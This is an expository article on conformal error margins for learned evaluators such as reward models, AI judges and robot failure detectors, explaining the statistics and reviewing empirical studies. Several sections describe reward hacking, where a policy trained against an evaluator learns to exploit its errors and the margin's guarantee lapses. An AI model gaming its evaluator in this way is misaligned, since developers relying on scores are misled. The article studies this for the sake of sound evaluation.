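# Conformal error margins for learned evaluators, and why they lapse when a policy is trained against the evaluator

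## What does an error margin on a learned evaluator claim?

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another system. Examples include reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to train a language model, and AI judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to grade. In robotics, success detectors use camera images to detect whether an arm has finished its task. All of these evaluators make mistakes. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a batch of cases with known outcomes to put an error margin around each score, so that the true outcome falls within the margin a stated share of the time. The method assumes that later cases come from the same source as that batch, which stops being true once developers train the other system to raise its score.

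Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions. This model is the *policy*, and one complete attempt at one question is a *rollout*, z. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second model, the *evaluator* (many papers say "verifier"), checked each rollout against every criterion. The rollout's score, V(z), is the weighted share of criteria that the evaluator credited, a number between 0 and 1.

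Suppose physicians grade a few hundred of the answers by the same rubric. Their grade is the *reference outcome* Y, the result the evaluator ought to predict, and it costs money to obtain. In other fields, Y comes from an experiment or an exact check, such as running a program's tests. The *error* of a score V is E = V − Y. If the judge gives an answer 0.80 and the physicians give it 0.65, the error is 0.15. A positive error means the judge's score was too high.

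### Why evaluators replace people

The physicians could in principle grade every answer, but it would take them decades. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared pieces of finished work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The medical training run produced about a million answers to grade, with sixteen answers to each of 12,519 questions on each of five passes through the set. At an hour each, grading them would take some 480 working years. A physician would grade a short answer much faster, but even at five minutes each the work would take forty years, while the whole training run took a day and a half on sixteen graphics processors.

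In *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) define *availability* as a combination of the resources a verdict requires, how early in a rollout it arrives, and how often one can ask for it. Timing matters because a robot about to push a cup off a table, for example, needs the verdict before the cup falls. They contrast availability with *credibility*, which is how much we can infer about the task from a high score. Across the survey, credibility falls as availability rises.

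### What an agreement rate leaves out

Developers usually justify trust in an evaluator by reporting its agreement rate, the share of cases on which it and a human grader reach the same verdict. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found rates between 66% and 96% in thirteen studies, with a median of 83%. Such rates help in choosing between two evaluators but are much less informative about any single answer.

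One problem with raw agreement is that some of it can occur by chance. If nine answers in ten are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time. The healthcare review cites a study in which raw agreement was 80% but Cohen's kappa was 0.59. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

An agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors, because it counts undeserved credit and withheld credit alike as disagreement. Anyone worried about bad answers passing as good ones needs the rate of undeserved credit separately. On the medical criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the vote on 82.9% of criteria, gave undeserved credit on 10.3% and withheld deserved credit on 6.8%. A weaker candidate,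 Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave undeserved credit on 37.1% and withheld deserved credit on 1.0%. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) also found more leniency than strictness when it compared GPT-5.5 with human clinicians. On a sample of 50 items, the model was too lenient sixteen times and too strict once.

The size of a judge's errors and where they occur also matter. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, found a respectable correlation of 0.76 between its judge and human graders, but the judge's scores were off by an average of 10.8 raw points, or 2.7 grade points. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries and counted cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples were cycles, depending on the judge, yet a third to a half of the documents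 contained at least one. That second figure is less alarming than it sounds, since each document's eight summaries yield 56 triples and a single cycle is enough for the document to count. The worst document is more concerning, because 30% of one judge's triples there were cycles, against an average of 4.1%.

Wan and colleagues add that an agreement rate holds only for the kind of rollout it was measured on. They cite a robot evaluator whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video and simulator-generated video of the same tasks. Language-model evaluators show a similar dependence. The BenGER judge passed a formal test for replacing a human expert on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by language models. GDPval's grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, a pattern that Patwardhan and colleagues connect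 with the known tendency of models to favour their own output. An evaluator's accuracy therefore depends on the material it judges, and that material keeps changing while a policy is trained.

### What the margin states

A margin is a number q that turns a score into a statement about the reference outcome. For the medical judge it might read: for at least 90% of answers, the physicians' grade is no lower than the score minus q. In symbols,

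P(Y ≥ V − q) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the tolerated miss rate, here 0.1. Since E = V − Y, this is the same as saying that the error exceeds q in at most one case in ten. With q = 0.20, a score of 0.80 supports the statement that the grade is at least 0.60. A two-sided version adds q above the score as well and bounds errors in both directions. *Coverage* is the share of rollouts whose reference outcome does lie inside the interval. Conformal prediction finds q from the errors on a *calibration set*, held-out rollouts with known reference outcomes that serve no other purpose.

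The 90% coverage is an average over the whole pool of rollouts. Gupta and Kumar note that their own guarantee is also an average and does not hold for each document. Coverage could be 98% on the easy four-fifths of the questions and 58% on the hard fifth and still average 90%. For a physician who sees only hard cases, the bound would then hold only 58% of the time. The margin also doesn't limit the size of a miss, so the remaining 10% of answers may fall far below the bound.

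The margin also inherits any flaws in Y, and its guarantee covers only the reference it was set against. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used summaries that three people had each rated from 1 to 5, and took the average rating as the truth. That is sensible, but the choice of reference can matter a great deal. In one study from the healthcare review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

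This claim differs from the claim that the evaluator's average error is small, though people easily confuse the two. If a judge scores half of all answers 0.3 too high and the other half 0.3 too low, its average error is zero, but its 90% margin is 0.3. Another judge that scores every answer exactly 0.1 too high is biased, but a margin of 0.1 always covers its error.

An error margin also differs from *calibration* in the forecaster's sense, which is unrelated to the calibration set. A success detector is calibrated in this sense if about 70% of the rollouts to which it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed, and likewise for other scores. Wan and colleagues list calibration as a separate quantity to report, measured as the score minus the observed success rate at that score. Suppose a robot succeeds seven times in ten and a detector gives every rollout 0.7. The detector is perfectly calibrated.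 But Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the detector overestimates Y by 0.7 on every failure, and failures make up 30% of the rollouts. A margin that may miss only 10% of the time therefore has to be 0.7. This margin is valid but visibly too wide to be useful, since it only puts the outcome at 0 or above, which is always true.

### Four uses of a score

How much an error matters depends on what happens to the score next. Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses.

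| Use | What the score decides | Where the rollouts come from | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curation | which recorded rollouts enter a training set | a fixed collection, made without the score | the next policy learns from failures |
| Ranking | which policy, saved version or action comes out ahead | ordinary sampling | the wrong version ships |
| Training reward | which behaviour becomes more probable | a policy that adapts to the score | the policy satisfies the evaluator without doing the task |
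| Runtime gate | whether an action may go ahead | a running control loop, with milliseconds to decide | damaged hardware |

The survey separates curation and ranking from the lower two uses in this list. In curation and ranking, the rollouts exist before anyone applies the score, so they haven't been optimized to score well, and the survey holds that errors average out over the collection. The lower two uses involve a search for answers that score well. If the judge overrates a rare kind of answer by 0.5, the error hardly affects a ranking when that kind turns up once in ten thousand rollouts. But a training process that rewards high scores can find that kind of answer and make it common.

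The line is a good one, though less sharp than the table suggests. Errors average out only if they run in both directions, and those of the medical judges above do not. Picking the best of many is also a mild form of search. If a developer keeps the ten highest-scoring answers out of a hundred, the ten will contain more than their share of overestimates, and a margin that covers 90% of the hundred may cover a smaller share of the ten. On the other side of the line, a margin is more likely to hold for a runtime gate over a frozen policy than for a training reward. Wan and colleagues accept that a conformal failure detector keeps its guarantee for a frozen policy and that the guarantee weakens when the policy trains against the detector. The difference is whether the score influenced which rollouts were generated.

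### How training raises a score

Reinforcement learning is the usual form of that influence. Here π0 is the policy before training against the evaluator, and πt is the policy after t rounds. In the medical runs, the policy wrote sixteen answers to each question and the judge scored them. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then adjusted the policy's parameters to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Only the scores enter this calculation, so an answer that earns 0.9 for sound medical content is reinforced as strongly as one that earns 0.9 because the judge misread it.

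Developers commonly add a brake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the errors of the reward model. The training objective therefore becomes

average score of πt − β · KL(πt ‖ π0),

where β sets the strength of the brake and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the form that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) use in *A Comedy of Estimators*, one takes rollouts from the new policy, divides the probability of each under πt by its probability under π0, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours rollouts that the old one rarely produced.

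As a toy example, suppose π0 writes answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and the judge scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.7. Training shifts the mix to 90% A, which raises the average score from 0.80 to 0.88. The probability ratios are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, their natural logarithms are 0.59 and −1.61, and the average of these logarithms under the new mix is 0.37. With β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.0037, far smaller than the 0.08 gain in score, so the shift improves the objective, and the best policy writes A practically always. With β = 1 the best mix is only about 55% A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the general result as a tilt of the starting policy towards high-reward responses, slight when β is large and strong when it is small.

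Mahmoud and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.01. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers, so the toy calculation does not apply directly to their runs. But Y is absent from their objective too, so the penalty for moving towards answer A is the same whether the physicians would have given A a 0.9 or a 0.4.

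## How does conformal prediction produce a margin with guaranteed coverage?

The commonly used version of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction, in which developers divide the labelled data into two parts. They build the evaluator on one part and use the other, the calibration set, to set the margin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also describes full conformal prediction, which uses every labelled case for both purposes. But full conformal prediction requires refitting the model for every value the outcome might take, which is impractical for an evaluator with billions of parameters.

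### Setting the margin

For the medical judge, the procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the evaluator. Its parameters, its prompt and the rubric stay as they are from here on.
2. Collect n rollouts that played no part in building the evaluator, and have physicians grade them.
3. Compute the error of each one, E = V − Y.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th as the margin q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
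5. For each new rollout with score V, state that Y ≥ V − q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.20, the margin is 0.20, and nine of the 99 errors are larger.

The n + 1 in the formula counts the new rollout along with the n graded ones. Suppose the physicians have graded ten answers. The error of a new answer is equally likely to fall into any of eleven positions relative to the ten old errors. Nine of those positions lie below the ninth smallest error, so using that error as the margin would give coverage of 9/11, or 82%, even though it covers exactly 90% of the graded answers. The formula instead gives k = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the margin is the largest of the ten errors and coverage is 10/11, or 91%.

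The formula also sets a minimum number of labels. With eight graded answers and α = 0.1, k is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight errors. The method then sets q to infinity, so the bound holds but is useless. A finite margin requires at least nine graded answers at α = 0.1 and at least 99 at α = 0.01. At either minimum, q is the largest error in the calibration set, so one outlying grade can determine it.

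Because E is signed, q can be negative. If a judge is so strict that it underrates more than nine answers in ten, the 90th smallest error will usually be below zero, and the lower bound will be higher than the score itself. A two-sided interval, V ± q, takes q from the sorted absolute errors in the same way. A variant that Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise computes a separate margin for each side, each with a miss rate of α/2. It needs more labels but limits overrating separately, whereas the misses of the absolute-error interval could all be cases of overrating.

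### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order. Less formally, if someone shuffled the new rollout in among the n calibration rollouts, the shuffled list would give no information about which one was new. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool of questions, although these are not independent, because a question cannot be drawn twice.

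Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) give the standard proof, which uses the ranks of the errors, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. E₁, …, Eₙ are the calibration errors, and Eₙ₊₁ is the still unknown error on the new rollout. We assume for now that no two errors are equal and that k is at most n.

1. The bound holds for the new rollout exactly when Eₙ₊₁ ≤ q. This follows from the definition of E.
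2. Eₙ₊₁ ≤ q exactly when Eₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 errors. If it is below the k-th smallest old error, at most k − 1 old errors lie below it. If it is above, at least k do.
3. Eₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have each rank from 1 to n + 1. *This is the line where exchangeability enters.*
4. The probability that its rank is k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of the rounding up.

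Step 3 relies on exchangeability. The evaluator is frozen, so the same rule turns every case into an error, and if the cases are exchangeable, the errors are too. Swapping the new rollout with any calibration rollout therefore leaves the joint distribution unchanged, which means the new error is as likely to be the largest as any other. One of the n + 1 errors has to be the largest, so each has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the largest. The same argument works for every other rank.

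If no two errors can be equal, coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target of 1 − α. Ties can raise it further, but the guarantee of at least 1 − α still holds. The success detector that gave every rollout a 0.7 could make only two different errors, so its margin covered every rollout instead of 90%.

The four steps produce a valid margin even if the evaluator is poor. Suppose a judge ignores the answer and outputs a random number between 0 and 1, and the physicians' grades are also spread evenly over that range. The error then exceeds q with probability (1 − q)²/2, which equals 0.1 at q ≈ 0.55. With a large calibration set, the method gives about that margin, and the grade is at least the score minus 0.55 for 90% of answers. A judge whose errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 would get a margin of about 0.13. A score of 0.80 from this better judge puts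 the grade at 0.67 or above, while the same score from the random judge puts it at 0.25 or above, a bound too loose to be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates make the general point that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the result depends on the underlying model.

### What exchangeability requires of an evaluation

In an actual evaluation, exchangeability requires the calibration questions and the later questions to come from the same pool, in the same proportions. The same policy has to answer them with the same sampling settings, such as the length limit and the temperature (the amount of randomness with which a language model picks its words). The grading also has to stay the same. A new panel of physicians with a stricter reading of the rubric changes Y, and a provider that updates a hosted judge model changes V. Any of these changes would help the statistician tell which items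 in the shuffled list came from calibration, so the items would no longer be exchangeable.

The guarantee also requires developers to keep the calibration set out of every decision about the evaluator, including decisions that do not look like training. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of choosing between two finished models by their error on the calibration set. This voids the guarantee even though neither model was fitted to that set, because the chosen model's errors there are small partly by chance and will tend to be larger on new cases. Trying ten prompts for a judge and keeping the one that agrees best with the calibration grades is the same mistake with more candidates. A developer who wants to compare prompts needs separate labelled rollouts.

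Repeated rollouts on the same task break exchangeability in a way that is easier to overlook. The policy in the medical runs wrote sixteen answers to each question, and if a judge misreads the rubric for one question, it will probably overrate many of the sixteen. Suppose a developer calibrates on all sixteen answers to each of five questions and applies the margin to an answer to a new question. The 80 calibration errors are clustered by question and the new error belongs to none of the clusters, so the 81 errors are not exchangeable. In the extreme case, all answers to a question share one error. The margin is the 73rd smallest of the 80 errors, which is then the largest of the five questions' errors. A new question has a larger error than all five with probability 1/6, so coverage is 83% instead of 90%. If the developer had counted questions instead of answers, n would have been 5, which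 is too small for the formula to give a finite margin.

The remedy is to treat each task as one case. One can either draw one answer at random for each question or compute one number per question, such as the largest of its sixteen errors. Calibrating on the largest error gives a stronger guarantee, because the bound then holds for all sixteen answers at once on 90% of new questions. Similarly, if a robot's success detector gives a score at every step, a rollout of 500 steps supplies only one case for calibration, and several rollouts of the same task in the same room may together count as only one.

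### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new rollout. A developer usually has one calibration set and keeps using it. That fixes q, which then covers some fixed share of future rollouts, which I call the realised coverage.

 For independent draws without ties, it follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1:

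realised coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 0.90 and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) = 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of this size give a margin that covers less than 90% of future rollouts.

| Calibration rollouts | Error that becomes q | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance that it is below 85% |
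|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives realised coverage between 88% and 92%. Collecting that many labels is cheap for images but expensive when physicians have to provide them.

A developer who cannot collect a thousand labels can use a wider margin to reduce the risk of low coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose the rank so that realised coverage reaches the target with a stated probability, provided the draws are independent. With 99 rollouts, taking the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th brings realised coverage to at least 90% for about 94% of calibration sets. The increase in the margin depends on how large the worst errors are.

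Measuring coverage on fresh rollouts adds more noise, because the test batch is also finite. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of the observed coverage, assuming exchangeability. With 99 calibration rollouts and 100 test rollouts, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 85% on such a batch is weak evidence of a problem.

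### Coverage for a particular kind of rollout

The guarantee also averages over kinds of rollout, and more calibration data does not change that. Statisticians call this *marginal* coverage. *Conditional* coverage would hold at 90% for each input, including hard questions.

No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem from earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman: if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring.

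The proof is short and can be illustrated with the medical judge. Suppose we pick any answer z and any grade, say 0.05, and compare the real pool with a second pool that is identical except that one draw in a million yields exactly z with the grade 0.05. A calibration set of 99 rollouts has less than one chance in ten thousand of containing this planted case, so the method almost always computes the same interval for z in both pools. In the second pool, almost every occurrence of z is the planted case, because ordinary draws practically never produce exactly that answer. Conditional coverage therefore requires the interval for z to include 0.05 at least 90% of the time in the second pool. Since the intervals almost always match, the interval must include 0.05 about as often in the real pool. The same argument works for any grade, and the planted case can be made arbitrarily rare, so the interval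 in the real pool must include each possible grade at least 90% of the time. For grades between 0 and 1, such an interval is hardly more informative than the whole range.

The theorem is about continuous inputs, and text is discrete, but a long answer almost never recurs word for word, so a calibration set is just as uninformative about it. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites related impossibility results even for the conditional mean and median, so an evaluator's average error on one particular input can't be certified without assumptions either.

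Barber and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which coverage has to hold for every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the pool. A simple way to keep the miss rate in each such subgroup to at most α is to keep the overall miss rate to at most αδ, which works even if all the misses fall into one subgroup of size δ. For 90% coverage in every tenth of the pool, this method needs 99% coverage overall. With 99 calibration rollouts, that means using the largest error in the set as the margin. Their main result is that no method can do essentially better than this crude one in expected interval length.

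A developer can, however, guarantee coverage within groups that are named in advance. The developer sorts the questions into cardiology, paediatrics and so on, and computes a separate q for each group from that group's calibration rollouts. The rank argument applies inside each group, so each has its own 90% coverage guarantee. Every group needs at least nine labelled rollouts for a finite margin at α = 0.1, and 99 to bring the standard deviation of its realised coverage down to 3 percentage points. The groups can also depend on the reference outcome. For a success detector, the developer can require 90% coverage among the failures alone, which are the only rollouts that the detector can overrate. The method then tests each possible outcome against the calibration cases that had that outcome.

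### Margins that vary with the rollout

Separate groups give a handful of different margins. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano et al., 2019) introduced a method that gives each rollout its own margin. The method trains a model to estimate how low and how high the reference outcome might plausibly be, then corrects those estimates with a calibration set.

For a lower bound at α = 0.1, one trains a model ℓ(z) to estimate the 10th percentile of the physicians' grades for answers like z. The usual training loss charges 0.9 for each unit by which the estimate is above the actual grade and 0.1 for each unit by which it is below. A model that minimises this loss settles where about one grade in ten falls below its estimate. In practice the estimates will be somewhat off, so the developer computes ℓ(z) − Y on every calibration rollout, takes the k-th smallest value as q exactly as before,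 and reports the bound

Y ≥ ℓ(z) − q.

Suppose the judge gives 0.80 to an answer about a common infection and to another about a rare disease, and that ℓ is 0.70 for the first and 0.35 for the second. With q = 0.03, the lower bounds ℓ − q are 0.67 and 0.32, so the margins below the score are 0.13 and 0.48. The two-sided version trains a lower model ℓ(z) and an upper model u(z), usually for the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its error on a calibration rollout is the larger of ℓ(z) − Y and Y − u(z), and its interval runs from ℓ(z) − q to u(z) + q. If the original interval from ℓ(z) to u(z) is wider than the target coverage requires, q is negative and the interval shrinks.

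The guarantee for the resulting interval is still marginal, so coverage can be poor for rare diseases if ℓ is badly wrong about them, and a single correction q for all rollouts will not repair it. The method also needs labelled rollouts to train ℓ, in addition to those in the calibration set. But when the quantile model is good, the intervals often come close to conditional coverage. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) tested the method against a close rival on simulated and real data and found that the method typically gave tighter intervals.

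A simpler alternative is to divide each absolute error by a measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of the judge's scores when it grades the same answer several times. The margin is then q times that spread. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression where feasible, because a measure of spread is not necessarily related to the percentile required for the margin.

### Bounding an expected loss

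All the margins so far limit how often the bound fails and say nothing about how badly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from the frequency of misses to the average of a loss. The loss L(λ) depends on an adjustable parameter λ. It has to fall, or at least not rise, as λ increases, and it may never exceed some known maximum B. Given calibration losses L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ), one chooses the smallest λ for which

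(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the calibration rollouts and the new one are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new rollout at this λ is at most α, which is now a tolerated average loss. (The theorem also assumes that the strictest setting of λ brings every loss down to α or below.)

For the medical judge, λ can be the margin itself and the loss can be the shortfall, the amount by which the physicians' grade falls below the bound V − λ. A grade of 0.50 under a bound of 0.60 is a shortfall of 0.10, and a grade above the bound counts as zero. The shortfall cannot exceed 1, so B = 1. With n = 99 and a tolerated average of 0.02, the shortfalls of the calibration rollouts and the new rollout may total at most 2. The new rollout's shortfall is counted as 1, the maximum, so the 99 calibration shortfalls may total at most 1, an average of about 0.01. With 49 calibration rollouts, the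 total allowed is only 1, so every calibration shortfall must be zero and λ has to be as large as the largest calibration error.

The B in the formula accounts for the new rollout, as the n + 1 does in ordinary conformal prediction. If the loss on the new rollout were known, one could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average over all n + 1 losses at or below α. By exchangeability, the new loss is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected value at that λ would also be at most α. The formula replaces the unknown loss with its maximum, B, so the λ it chooses is at least as large. A larger λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary margin. For example, with n = 99 and α = 0.1, it allows nine misses in the calibration set, so λ is the 90th smallest error.

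Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. They defined the loss as the share of true polyp pixels that the model missed, and set the tolerated average at 0.1. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781 others and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 0.0987, just under the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Losses on individual splits fell both above and below 0.1.

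The loss must not rise with λ, which excludes some quantities that developers would most like to control. Suppose a gate releases an answer only if its score exceeds λ. Raising λ cannot increase the share of *all* answers that are both released and bad, so the method can hold that share to at most 5%. But if the gate releases only a tenth of the answers, half of the released ones could be bad within that limit. The share of bad answers among the *released* ones can rise with λ, because if the judge gives its highest scores to some kind of bad answer, a stricter threshold removes good answers first. For losses that can rise with λ, *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the same recipe can fail almost completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. Replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at the current setting or any stricter one fixes this, but tends to produce a very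 conservative λ unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

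## How well do conformal margins work on today's judges, reward models and failure detectors?

Researchers have put conformal margins around AI judges that rate text, reward models that score a solution step by step, and detectors that monitor robots for signs of failure. Some work also uses them during training, but the systems discussed here stay frozen between calibration and testing, which should be the easiest case for the guarantee.

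### Intervals around an AI judge's ratings

Sheng and colleagues had three language models rate texts from 1 to 5. The texts included 1,600 summaries, which people had rated for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance, and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers, which people had rated for overall quality. The researchers used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and repeated everything over 30 random splits. The target coverage was 90%.

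Sheng and colleagues compute most of their intervals from the judge's logits, the weights a language model assigns to each possible next word before it writes one. A judge may output a 4 when a 5 was almost as probable or when every other rating was much less probable, and the logits distinguish these cases. They fed the logits for "1" to "5" into seven regression methods, including conformalized quantile regression, to estimate the corresponding range of human ratings. This works only with judges whose provider reveals the logits.

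Each human rating is the average of three whole-number ratings, so it can take only 13 values between 1 and 5, spaced a third of a point apart. A regression method can produce interval endpoints that fall between these values, such as 3.4 and 4.9. Sheng and colleagues round each endpoint to the nearest possible rating, so 3.4 to 4.9 becomes 3.33 to 5. Rounding can't lower coverage, because rounding inwards removes only values that no rating can take, and rounding outwards can only add ratings. In their tests, many of the missed ratings lay just beyond an endpoint, so rounding raised coverage by up to 15 percentage points while hardly changing the average width.

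The table gives R2CCP's results for one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. R2CCP divides the scale into narrow bins and estimates a probability for each. Sheng and colleagues found that it best balanced coverage and width.

| What people rated | Calibration cases | Average width after rounding | Coverage before rounding | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 800 | 0.68 | 90.4% | 91.6% |
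| Summaries: fluency | 800 | 0.89 | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Summaries: relevance | 800 | 1.99 | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Summaries: coherence | 800 | 2.30 | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | about 100 | 1.80 | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | about 100 | 1.82 | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Reasoning: DROP | about 100 | 2.25 | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | about 100 | 2.91 | 87.0% | 90.6% |

Coverage is on target for the summaries even before rounding, but not for the reasoning answers. Another method, CHR, did much worse on the reasoning answers, with coverage of 69% to 79% before rounding when GPT-4o mini was the judge. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the small calibration sets caused the shortfall, and they found that average coverage rose as they added calibration data.

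Small calibration sets can't fully explain the low coverage, because exact split conformal prediction keeps its average coverage at any calibration size. With about 100 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the average over 30 splits has a standard error of less than one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the 69% coverage either. These methods must depart from the exact procedure, perhaps by using the same labels to fit and calibrate the regression. Two other methods, which treat the judge's token probabilities as the probabilities of the ratings, covered only about 14% of the fluency ratings with GPT-4o mini. A developer who uses a ready-made conformal method should therefore measure its coverage on fresh labels before trusting it.

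### Are the intervals narrow enough to be useful?

On a scale from 1 to 5, any interval wider than 2 points contains the middle mark, 3. The average interval for coherence is 2.30 points wide, so it cannot show whether a summary is better or worse than a 3. The interval for relevance is right at the 2-point limit. For CosmosQA the average width is close to 3, and an interval from 2 to 5 rules out only the lowest of the five ratings. The other methods don't solve the problem. Conformalized quantile regression reached 96% coverage on DROP with the same judge, but its average interval was 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans 4.

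The intervals for consistency and fluency are much narrower, but that is little evidence that the judge is good. Its fluency ratings were off by 1.5 points on average, and even the midpoints of its intervals had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with the human ratings. Intervals from such an uninformative judge can be narrow only if the human ratings lie close together. A developer could ignore the judge, put one fixed interval around the bulk of the human ratings and do almost as well. The width of an interval is therefore only meaningful relative to the spread of the reference outcomes.

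Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's rating with the midpoint of the interval. On fluency, this reduced the average error from 1.55 points to 0.46, but the rank correlation with the human ratings barely changed, from 0.387 to 0.391. The midpoint corrects a judge that rates everything too harshly without making it better at telling a fluent summary from a clumsy one.

One proposal is to use interval width to decide which ratings need a human check, since a wide interval suggests that the rating is unreliable. This is sensible, but the coverage guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all texts, and some intervals might be narrow because the regression is overconfident about those texts. A developer who wants to accept ratings with narrow intervals without review should calibrate separately on texts that receive narrow intervals.

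### Do three judges give a better interval than one?

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the same three judges on the same data. The method uses 40% of the dataset to build an interval for each judge. It then averages the three lower endpoints and the three upper endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the others, even when they agree because they share the same mistakes. Another 10% of the data is used to correct the width of the combined interval. Liu proves that the corrected interval contains the human rating at least 90% of the time if the cases are exchangeable.

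Combining the three judges gave results close to their average. For coherence, the single-judge R2CCP intervals were 2.62, 2.30 and 2.44 points wide, and the combined interval was 2.44. Averaging endpoints always gives an interval of average width, so only the final correction could have made it narrower. Coverage was also close to the average. With CHR on CosmosQA, the single judges covered 73%, 77% and 73%, and the combination covered 74%. The final correction should have raised this to about 90%, so the reported runs can't have followed the theorem's procedure exactly.

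The combination avoids the worst coverage of any single judge, which Liu interprets as a gain in stability, but an average always does this. If the judges' scores were averaged before calibration, independent errors would partly cancel and the margin would shrink. These results don't show such a gain, and for coherence DeepSeek alone gave a narrower interval than the combination at the same coverage.

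### Reward models that score unfinished solutions

A process reward model scores a solution after each step. Developers use it to decide which partial solutions a language model should continue. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) interpret the score as the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from that point.

They estimated this probability by repeated sampling. The language model wrote eight solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, then eight continuations from every intermediate step of each solution. The reference outcome is the fraction of continuations that reach the answer in the answer key, so six correct continuations out of eight give 0.75. This fraction depends on the language model as well as on the partial solution, because a strong model may correctly finish a solution that a weak model cannot.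 The reward model's only input is the text, so it gives a partial solution the same score whichever model continues it.

The raw scores were far too optimistic. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open reward model, on partial solutions from six language models. They measured its expected calibration error by grouping the partial solutions by score and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its actual success rate. The error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a standard problem set, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on 60 harder problems from the AIME competition. In the worst case, 97% of the squared error came from overestimates.

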